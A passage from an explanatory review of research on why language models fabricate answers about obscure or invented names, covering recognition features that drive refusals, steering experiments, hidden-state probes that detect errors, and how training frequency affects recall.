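The results have limits, however. They average over guesses based on the prompt and guesses based on the name, and the latter must use the name somewhere. The models are also old, and unlike those in the SyntHal tests, most were not trained to refuse. Saynova and colleagues studied seven relations and didn't compare linear with nonlinear ones.

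Their work also suggests that some of what researchers took for recall in earlier studies may have been successful guessing. Those studies relied on 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. According to Saynova and colleagues, the model could have used a shortcut for 510 of them, and 365 concern facts so obscure that it had probably not memorized them.

### What a fictional name leaves behind

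*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) examined what information a shortcut from the name might use. It compared pairs of prompts in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, with one prompt about a real person or place and the other about a fictional one. Subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels what the two prompts have in common. Multiplying the difference by the unembedding matrix then gives tokens characteristic of the real or the fictional prompt.

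| Prompt | Completion | Characteristic tokens at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the | Tesla coil | Tesla, alternating, electric |
| Ludvig von Vogelkirche, born in 1859, invented the | first practical electric motor | Vog, v, von |
| Marie Curie, born in 1867, discovered | the elements polonium and radium | radio, Radiation, radioactive |
| Helena Brandström, born in 1871, discovered | a new species of moth | Brand, M, H |

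The model retrieves related facts for the real names but only fragments of the names themselves for the fictional ones. Vogelkirche's name has more tokens than Tesla's, which could distort the comparison, so Tuomi repeated it with the invented name Halvard Kessler and real names with the same number of tokens. Tesla, Curie and Newton again produced tokens related to their work, while Kessler produced fragments and unrelated words.

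The comparison doesn't show why the model credits Vogelkirche with the electric motor. Both prompts ask for an invention, so the subtraction removes whatever that request contributes, and that contribution may be what produces the fabricated answer.

Phi-2 gave the height of Mount Cook in New Zealand as 3,724 metres and that of the fictional Mount Silverhorn as about 2,800 metres. Its uncertainty, measured by how widely it spread probability over possible next tokens, was almost the same for both. But the characteristic tokens for Mount Cook were "volcano", "climbers" and "Peaks", while those for Mount Silverhorn were "1100", "1200" and "1300". The Silverhorn tokens are the kind of number the question calls for, but they show no trace of a particular mountain.

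This evidence comes from a few hand-picked examples in one small model. Tuomi points out that tokens that don't reach the top of the list may still be present more weakly. An unfamiliar name could therefore carry information that the method misses. For example, a Scandinavian-looking name such as Brandström might well contain a hint about nationality, which would be enough to guess a birthplace.

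### Mistaken for a namesake

A model can have associations with an obscure name because a better-known person or organization shares part of it. The data set of Hernandez and colleagues lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor. Rohweder and colleagues applied their entity lens, which estimates what OLMo-3-7B is likely to output about a subject, and the top token was "whistlebl". They trace this to Advokatfirmaet Thommessen, a law firm known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel much better. The first names apparently did too little to override the surnames' associations.

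The same thing can happen with subjects that aren't people. The star name "rho01 Cnc" brought up "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools.

A shared first name can also lead a model to the wrong person. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a prompt about Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur, for which associations with Elon Musk dominated the model's final layer. The prompt's description of Ganor probably made the confusion worse, since Musk is also known for founding technology companies.

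On the linear-map account, these subjects differ from Busu Bobaka because their representations contain real attributes that belong to someone else. A map that extracts occupations correctly could therefore return "rabbi" for Barry Sobel, and the error would be in the subject lookup, not the map. Such an answer might also be harder to recognize as unfounded, because the model has retrieved an actual fact.

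Current commercial models still report recognizing some invented names. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three models the names of 995 public figures and nearly a thousand invented names, and asked whether each belonged to a specific real person. They instructed the models not to guess, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported recognizing 5.1% of the invented names, GPT-5.6 Luna 14.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 19.9%. Some of these answers may be correct, because the researchers excluded only the names of fairly prominent people, and an invented name can belong to someone less prominent.

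Researchers also changed famous names by a single character. The models linked between 66% and 95% of the altered names to the famous person. The prompt had asked the models to point out such resemblances, so confusion alone does not explain the result.

A model that detects a resemblance won't necessarily use it in an answer. In another task, the models had to label a person's occupation from a short text that didn't mention the person's work. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the remembered occupation for 17% of the famous names, but only about 1% of the slightly altered ones and none of the invented ones. The other two models never did. The instructions restricted the models to what the text stated or clearly implied and offered "cannot determine" as a label, so declining was much easier than in a quiz that asks for a short phrase.

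## How does a model come to answer or to decline?

Even when a model has no information about a subject, the relation alone can make a sport or a profession its top-ranked answer. To decline, the model therefore needs a separate signal that ranks a refusal above that answer. Two groups of researchers have found evidence of such a signal, which depends largely on whether the model recognizes the name in the question.

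### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands. Their training penalizes both inaccurate sums and sums with many terms. The resulting directions, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone of voice. In symbols,

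$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j(x)$ is its activation, which is zero for most features.

The researchers collected the names of nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about the attributes of each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest. This sorting is rough, since a model can guess a film's genre without having heard of the film.

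They then read the hidden state at the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

$$s_j = \text{share of known names with } a_j > 0 \;-\; \text{share of unknown names with } a_j > 0$$

A feature that is active on 90% of the known names and 10% of the unknown ones scores 0.8, the difference between the two. Reversing the subtraction finds features for unknown names. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, so a feature that responds only to famous basketball players would not rank highly.

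The best features came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top feature for unknown names is active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The top feature for known names is active on the correct versions. Ferrando and colleagues checked whether the features merely reflect how predictable a name's tokens are, and found almost no correlation.

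The features miss many cases, however. Gemma 2 2B's unknown feature was active on 53% of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and its known feature was active on 6%. When the researchers repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13%. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data for other reasons, which would explain part of the shortfall.

### Adding the directions to a chat model

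To test whether these directions affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the hidden states of the instruction-tuned models:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the question. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown direction made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about each type of subject, as well as a question about a famous basketball player.

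Adding the known direction had the opposite effect on a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player. The model normally declined to answer, but with the known direction it made something up. But across the 100 questions, the known direction reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. So the evidence that these directions can cause refusals is much better than the evidence that they can cause fabrications.

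The additions were also very large, with $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the hidden state. Changes this large can have odd effects. Without any addition, Gemma 2 2B answered that Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player unknown to the model, was born in Berlin. At $\alpha = 200$ it declined to answer, at 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,100 its reply was barely coherent.

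A different experiment avoids this problem. The researchers changed Gemma 2 2B's weights so that no attention head or MLP layer could write along the unknown direction. The model then refused far fewer questions about unknown subjects, so it seems to use this direction, or something that overlaps with it, when it declines.

The autoencoders were trained on the base models, but the directions they found also controlled refusals in the chat models. Pretraining had evidently produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and instruction tuning seems to have connected it to refusals. That signal may be why even the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused a third of the questions in SyntHal.

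The signal has little influence on a model's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a certain player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and adding the directions changed this only a little.

### Less attention to unfamiliar names

Recognition also affects the attention heads that carry a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, two of these heads add words such as "NBA" and "Clippers" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. Both heads attend more strongly to a known name than to an unknown one.

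How much weight a head gives a position depends partly on the hidden state there. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the unknown direction at a famous name made the heads attend to that name less, and adding the known direction at an unfamiliar name made them attend to it more. They compared these changes with the effects of ten randomly chosen features. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons were significant in the expected direction.

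| Model | Known direction raises attention | Unknown direction lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown feature passed nine of the ten comparisons even though the best one failed. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a single feature, but the features that best separate names don't always influence attention.

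An unfamiliar name thus makes the model more likely to refuse and reduces how much information it takes from the name. This fits experiments by Saynova and colleagues, in which blocking the model's access to an invented person's name barely changed the answer.

### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the same decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a component with 30 million features that is closely related to the sparse autoencoder. They then traced which features raised or lowered the activation of others on a particular prompt, and which affected the next token.

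One test used an invented person, Michael Batkin. Haiku completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked the question as a user would ask it, Haiku apologized and said it could find no record of him.

In the second case, features related to sport make the reply more likely to start with the name of a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features makes it more likely to start with an apology. The "can't answer" features have the stronger effect, so the reply starts with an apology.

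Features that are active in practically every conversation between a user and the assistant directly activate the "can't answer" features, even without evidence that Batkin is obscure. The tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names activate "unknown name" features, which also feed into the "can't answer" features. Haiku therefore seems to treat a question as unanswerable, and a name as unfamiliar, until something suppresses these features.

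When Haiku is asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers that he plays basketball.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features in the original model. When they activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

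However, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

A signal that depends on the name can't show whether the model has stored a particular fact. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he didn't write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku responded that it had no reliable information.

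Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough in the Karpathy prompt, Haiku declined to name a paper. It had apparently answered because it recognized his name, and then picked a paper that suited a deep learning researcher.

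Suppose the model picks the option with the highest logit, and take some invented values. The first token of a refusal has a logit of 5 by default, but a familiar name lowers it to 1. A plausible guess has a logit of 3.5. If the model has stored the fact, the right answer has a logit of 6 when the name is familiar, but only 4.5 when it is unfamiliar, because the attribute heads attend less to an unfamiliar name.

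| Name | Fact | Best answer | Refusal | Expected reply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Stored | 6 | 1 | Correct answer | Michael Jordan's sport |
| Familiar | Not stored | 3.5 | 1 | Fabricated answer | A paper by Karpathy |
| Unfamiliar | Stored | 4.5 | 5 | Unnecessary refusal | An athlete who appears only a few times in the training data |
| Unfamiliar | Not stored | 3.5 | 5 | Justified refusal | Michael Batkin's sport |

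The refusal has the same logit in both rows for familiar names, although the model should decline in one and answer in the other.

The table assumes a model with a strong default refusal. Busu Bobaka belongs in the last row, but Mistral Small 3 called him a YouTuber. If its refusal started at 3 instead of 5, the guess would win in the last row too. The guess's logit can also vary. If models give higher logits to guesses about more linear relations, they will refuse less often on those relations, as Lu and colleagues observed.

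### How far recognition runs ahead of knowledge

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured recognition and knowledge on the same names. Brzezinka asked four versions of the Polish language model Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, who various athletes were. The names included 42 famous athletes, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones.

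Even in the smallest model, a linear probe on the hidden state before the answer separated famous from invented names almost perfectly. Yet out of 42 famous athletes, the smallest model described 0 correctly in all five attempts, and the larger models described 2, 10 and 19. The grading was strict and also penalized answers cut off at the length limit, but under a more lenient standard the counts were still only 6, 16, 24 and 33. In a typical error, the model identified the athlete correctly but added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won.

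The Bielik models also almost never used their ability to distinguish the names. They declined twice in 2,520 answers, two thirds of which were about obscure or invented athletes. So a probe can find a very clear familiarity signal in a model that has hardly learned to refuse.

Refusals of famous names are rarer, but Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found that Gemma-4-12B, a newer model, refused to identify seven of 42 well-known Polish athletes. The study computed a familiarity score for each athlete from the model's activations before it responded. When a refused athlete was compared with an answered one, the refused athlete had the lower score about 95% of the time. These could be unnecessary refusals of the kind in the table's third row, but the comparison doesn't show whether Gemma could have described the seven athletes correctly.

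Among obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity score hardly predicted whether Gemma would refuse to answer. Hidden states from later layers predicted refusals well, so other information must influence the decision once a name is unfamiliar.

Training a model to refuse more doesn't easily stop it from inventing an answer when it recognizes the subject but doesn't know the fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on the model's associations with the subject from those that don't. Models trained to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated false answers refused only 28% of the questions that had led to associated ones. Training on 1,000 questions of the associated kind raised this only to 33%. The study's explanation is that the hidden states behind associated answers differ too much from subject to subject for the model to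 learn a common pattern.

Current commercial models recognize very many names. The three models in Wang and Song's study reported recognizing nearly all the public figures, including those in the third with the fewest page views. They also gave the right age and gender more than 97% of the time. The study doesn't show how often the models would fabricate an answer to a harder question about the same people, or whether they contain a circuit like Haiku's.

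### Replications and disagreements

The steering results also hold in at least one newer model. Brzezinka used the familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B to raise the refusal rate for well-known names from 24% to 100% and lower it for unknown ones from 73% to 0%. The second effect, which came from changing a single layer, is much stronger than the one Ferrando and colleagues achieved with their known direction. Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the study's twelve models that refused questions on its own, although probes could separate real from invented names in all four model families. Brzezinka therefore distinguishes a model's representation of familiarity from the policy that turns it into refusals.

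In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) concludes that the chat model Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and needs a trigger to refuse, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kazei asked the model 784 questions. It refused none of the 296 about facts from before its training data ended, though it got 156 of them wrong. It refused 147 of the 488 about later events, usually beginning the refusal with a remark about its knowledge cutoff.

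Dates may trigger refusals more than names do, since nearly all the questions about later events mention a year. The year can't be the whole explanation, though, because among these questions, a probe on the hidden state distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers 9.6 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier based on the question's text.

Two other models of similar size refused more often than Qwen when they couldn't answer correctly about the later events. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the time, compared with 37% for Qwen, and Gemma 2 2B was in between. The three models had almost the same overall accuracy, so their refusal rates don't simply reflect how much they know. Kazei attributes the difference to training after pretraining. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) likewise found that some models often decline to describe people they don't recognize,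 while others always produce a confident biography.

Kazei also tested what a refusal direction controls. For 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, the study added the direction to the model's hidden state just before the reply, at 0.9 times the hidden state's length. In 97% of cases the reply began like a refusal, typically with "As", but only 30% were refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without adding the direction, produced about the same share of refusals.

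Pushing the hidden state in the opposite direction, away from refusal, turned most refusals into wrong answers. When Kazei applied the same push to questions the model had answered correctly, 93% of the answers stayed correct. More than half stayed correct when the push was towards refusal, at up to 1.8 times the length of the hidden state. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply begins, not whether the model can retrieve the fact.

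In the earlier steering experiments, Ferrando and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so their count may include replies that began with an apology and then gave an answer. Kazei graded whole replies. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the models Ferrando and colleagues had used, the push turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals when it was many times longer than the hidden state, but only 30% to 40% when it was shorter. Pushes of the same lengths in random directions turned 3% to 20% into refusals. The two studies used different directions and added them at different points, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

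The Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* describes an informal test that failed to find a compact recognition circuit in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Removing 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for the invented name Michael Batkin lowered the probability of "basketball" from 73% to 42%. Removing the same number of random features lowered it about as much. Removing the 106 features that were active for all of Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein, but not for the invented names, had almost no effect.

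Adding Jordan's features to the Batkin prompt at double strength made "basketball" the top answer, with a probability of 12.5%. But those features probably include some for basketball itself, so the experiment may have just transferred Jordan's attributes to Batkin. And because a base model has no strong tendency to refuse, the test is weak evidence about the default refusal in Haiku.

### What the tools can miss

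A list of features only approximates what a hidden state contains. The autoencoder that Kazei applied to Qwen captured about half of the variation in the hidden states. One of its features could make the model begin all 30 test replies like a refusal, but no feature stood out as a marker of fabricated answers. Such a marker could exist in the half that the autoencoder missed. There may also be no marker, and the ordinary process of answering may produce a fabrication when the fact is missing.

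Circuit tracing has larger gaps. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose the published examples from the successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. It could therefore trace how Haiku's "can't answer" features lead to an apology, but would miss the effect that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma and Llama, where an unfamiliar name changes how strongly later heads attend to it.

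## Can a fabricated answer be told from a true one inside the model?

Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized Andrej Karpathy's name and credited him with a paper he didn't write, so a signal for familiar names can't catch every fabrication. A model's hidden states might still differ between right and wrong answers in some other way. If so, a program that monitors those states could flag fabrications without looking anything up. Researchers disagree about how well this works.

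Most of these studies score a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Probes that predict errors

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let four Mistral and Llama models answer questions freely and trained linear probes to predict from hidden states whether each answer was right. How well the probes worked depended on which token they read. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the last token of the reply. It reached 0.85 at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Detectors that used only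 the model's output scores reached at most 0.75.

The probes transferred poorly between tasks. A probe trained on one of ten data sets and tested on another rarely did better than the output scores, except when the tasks were similar, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have separate signals for different skills rather than one general signal for truth.

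The score of 0.76 at the end of the question means that some errors can be predicted before the model has written anything. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) tested this on individual facts about football players, films, cities and songs. A linear probe used the hidden state at the end of prompts such as "The director of the movie Inception is". In Gemma 2 2B, it predicted with 82% accuracy whether the model could recall the fact, compared with 51% for the baseline. Accuracy held up fairly well when the prompt included quotation marks or an unrelated sentence, but fell to 65% when other facts about the same subject came first.

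Tamoyan and colleagues defined recall in an unusual way, however. They counted a fact as known if the right answer's tokens mostly ranked among the model's top 500 predictions, and as forgotten if those tokens mostly ranked in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. They left out everything in between. A model that ranks the right director 300th will name somebody else, so some "known" facts lead to wrong answers. The probe may also partly detect which relation the prompt asks about. There are few film genres, for instance, so the right one will probably rank in the top 500 even for an unfamiliar film. They removed some prompts whose wording gave the label away, but that wouldn't remove this effect.

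*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) reports that hallucination predictions made before the answer is generated are most reliable when answers are short and come from a constrained set. On longer, multi-step tasks, detectors that also use the answer clearly do better.

### Judging text that someone else wrote

Some of the highest scores come from a different kind of test, which uses prewritten answers. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) gave true and false answers to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained detectors on the hidden states at the end of the text. A simple linear probe reached an average AUROC of 0.952. None of the twelve more complex detectors they built to test particular ideas about the signal did better.

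Most of the signal lay along one direction, the difference between the average hidden states of false and true texts:

$$\delta = \mu_{\text{false}} - \mu_{\text{true}}$$

Position along $\delta$ alone gave an AUROC of 0.834. Removing this direction from the hidden states reduced detection to chance. A linear probe also seems to be enough in other settings. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), small neural networks and linear probes differed by at most 0.01 in all twelve combinations of model and data set.

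But the models in the main experiment had only read other people's text and hadn't fabricated anything. In a small pilot, Lee, Seo and Lim applied the direction from prewritten answers to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated, and the AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance. So the main result shows that a simple probe can separate true from false statements a model reads, but not that it can detect the model's own fabrications. The directions also differed almost completely between the three data sets.

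### Errors that draw on the subject

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue that detection depends on how an error comes about. They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 for the fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates of real people, 12,293 questions in all. For every wrong answer, they ran the model again while blocking attention to the person's name. They then compared the next-token probabilities before ($P$) and after ($Q$) with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero if nothing changes:

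$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the change was larger than the average change for right answers, they called the error associated, because it draws on something the model has learned about the subject. Otherwise they called it unassociated. Llama made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. Some right answers presumably fall below the average for right answers too, so an "unassociated" error may still depend on the subject a little.

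Cheang and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of error with birthplaces, which weren't part of the test. A model that has no information about Brenda Johnston might write that she was born in Portland, which would be an unassociated error. Writing that Barack Obama was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu would be an associated error, because his name and Chicago often occur together in the training data. Confusing an obscure actor with a better-known namesake would probably also be an associated error.

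The researchers compared how the answers arise by disturbing three things layer by layer: the hidden states at the subject, the attention from the last position to the subject, and the hidden states at the last position. Right answers and associated errors depended on much the same places, while unassociated errors depended on all three far less. The attention result partly follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They regard the other two results as independent confirmation, but disturbing the subject's hidden states also changes what attention carries from there, so at least that test isn't fully independent.

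The hidden states at the end of the prompt show the same division. At layer 25 of Llama, their average cosine similarity was about 0.2 among both right answers and associated errors, but 0.5 among unassociated errors. The hidden states for different people become less similar when the model retrieves information about each person, but stay close to what the question's wording alone produces when it retrieves little.

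A detector can learn to recognize that cluster, but associated errors are scattered among the right answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama, with the first three detectors trained and tested separately on each kind of error.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
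| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Even a probe trained specifically on associated errors reached an AUROC of no more than 0.69 in Llama and 0.63 in Mistral. Asking the question five times and checking whether the answers agree gave an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated errors in Llama, but only 0.62 for associated ones. A model tends to spread its probability over many names when it makes an unassociated error but concentrate it on a few when it makes an associated one, so its confidence doesn't help identify associated errors.

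### Recall or truth?

These results suggest that the probes mainly measure whether the model has retrieved something about the subject. For obscure subjects, this is nearly as good as measuring whether the answer is true. Cheang and colleagues divided people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, compared with 34% and 14% in the most popular group. A detector that caught every unassociated error and missed every associated one would catch 99% of the errors about the least popular people but only 71% of those about the most popular, whom users probably ask about more often.

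Models trained to estimate their own reliability have a similar weakness. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a multiple-choice question right. On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked accuracy. In other domains, they tracked how strongly the model favoured one option, which is a poor guide when the model confidently favours a wrong one.

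Probes for the truth of statements can also go wrong by following the role a model is playing. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it, and the probes' outputs also shifted towards "true". Removing the probes' directions reduced the rise in accepted falsehoods by no more than 13%, so those directions contributed little to the answers, whatever they represent.

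### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has stored the right one. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. They asked each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt, and treated the fact as known only if all six answers were right. They then changed the prompt and asked the questions again.

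If the new prompt contained wrong answers to three other questions, the models got 11% to 24% of the known facts wrong. When the prompt instead asked for factual and precise answers, they still got 4% to 12% wrong. With that prompt, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The prompt had only one worked example instead of three, which may explain some of these errors. One of the small models that Jang and colleagues trained was even more sensitive to wording.

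Errors about facts the model knows call for a different remedy from errors caused by ignorance. Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors about known facts, depending on the model and prompt, but never more than 3.2% of the errors about unknown ones. Linear probes could partly distinguish the two kinds of error from each other and from correct answers.

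Orgad and colleagues found more direct evidence that a model can have better information than its answer shows. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose the one most likely to be right. For some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) suggest how such a gap can develop in training. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, and tested whether the models could produce each answer and judge a proposed one. The models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. During further training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce answers much faster than the ability to judge them.

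The same gap appears in GPT 5.4, an earlier large commercial model from OpenAI. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it produced the right score 50% of the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judges a right and a wrong score for the same game separately, and the two judgments are independent, it will accept only the right one in $0.80 \times 0.88$, or about 70%, of cases and only the wrong one in $0.20 \times 0.12$, or 2.4%. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither. Comparing these judgments with producing the score is a little unfair, because blind guessing gets half of all yes-or-no judgments right but almost no basketball scores.

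Models also make errors when judging answers. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to a fact in the training text, the models switched to the new answer but often still accepted the old one, which nothing in the new text had marked as wrong. These tests covered only the models' replies, not their hidden states. Still, they may help explain why Orgad and colleagues' probes worked better when applied at the answer than at the end of the question. Once the model has written a name, later computation can compare it with what the model has stored. That comparison may not help much if the model has stored two rival answers.

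### Different mixtures of errors

Most of the apparent contradiction disappears once the mixture of errors is taken into account. If a fraction $p$ of a model's errors are associated, the overall AUROC of a given detector is a weighted average:

$$A = p\,A_{\text{associated}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{unassociated}}$$

A detector can have a high overall AUROC and still miss many of the associated errors. The best AUROCs for Llama in the table are 0.69 for associated errors and 0.93 for the rest. About 16% of Llama's errors were associated, so averaging the two scores by their share of errors gives an overall AUROC of 0.89. If a third of the errors were associated, it would be 0.85, the same as Orgad and colleagues' result on TriviaQA. This calculation is rough because the two scores come from separately trained probes and the two teams used different questions.

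Orgad and colleagues' data support this. They also trained probes to identify questions by how the model's answers varied across 30 samples. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. These groups don't exactly match the associated and unassociated errors, but confident errors were again harder to identify. The facts that Tamoyan and colleagues called forgotten were an even easier case than the questions with many different answers, because the right answer ranked near the bottom of the vocabulary.

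Researchers still disagree about what the signal means. A probe that detected only whether the model had retrieved something about the subject should struggle to pick the correct answer from several answers to the same question, but Orgad and colleagues' probe often picked it. Their probe read the tokens of the answer, usually in a middle or later layer, whereas Cheang and colleagues' best detector read the last token in the final layer. Testing a probe like Orgad and colleagues' on associated errors alone would show whether it can detect that "Obama was born in Chicago" is false, or only that the model associates him with the city.

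## Why does training produce models that guess?

A large model's training text may mention Barack Obama in many documents and an obscure actor in only one. How often a subject appears strongly affects whether the model can answer questions about it correctly. Frequency alone doesn't explain why the model still gives an answer when it can't give a correct one.

### Popular and obscure subjects

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when this count was higher, even at 176 billion parameters. The researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found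 that models were also more accurate about popular subjects in almost every relation they tested.

Newer models have a different problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that precedes it in the article, and as known only if the model could also usually answer each of four questions about it without the passage.

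GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Its recall differed much more between the two groups. Without step-by-step reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages but only 63.3% of those from the least viewed.

A wrong answer from these models about an obscure Wikipedia topic is therefore often a retrieval failure. Jang and colleagues found similar failures in small models, where the wording of the question made a great difference. In the 13 models, rewording made no significant difference, but asking for the subject instead of the object did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked for the object and 74% when asked for the subject.

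These results may not extend to people without a Wikipedia article, since training text probably repeats facts from Wikipedia more often than facts from, say, a local report about an amateur athlete. The passage may also have helped the models guess some of the "stored" facts, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable ones.

The models rarely declined to answer. Less than 5% of the replies were classed as neither correct nor incorrect, and these included partly correct answers as well as refusals. The prompt asked for only the answer, which discourages refusals. Still, the strongest models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning, so they must often have answered wrongly when they could have declined.

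### Common answers first, individual people later

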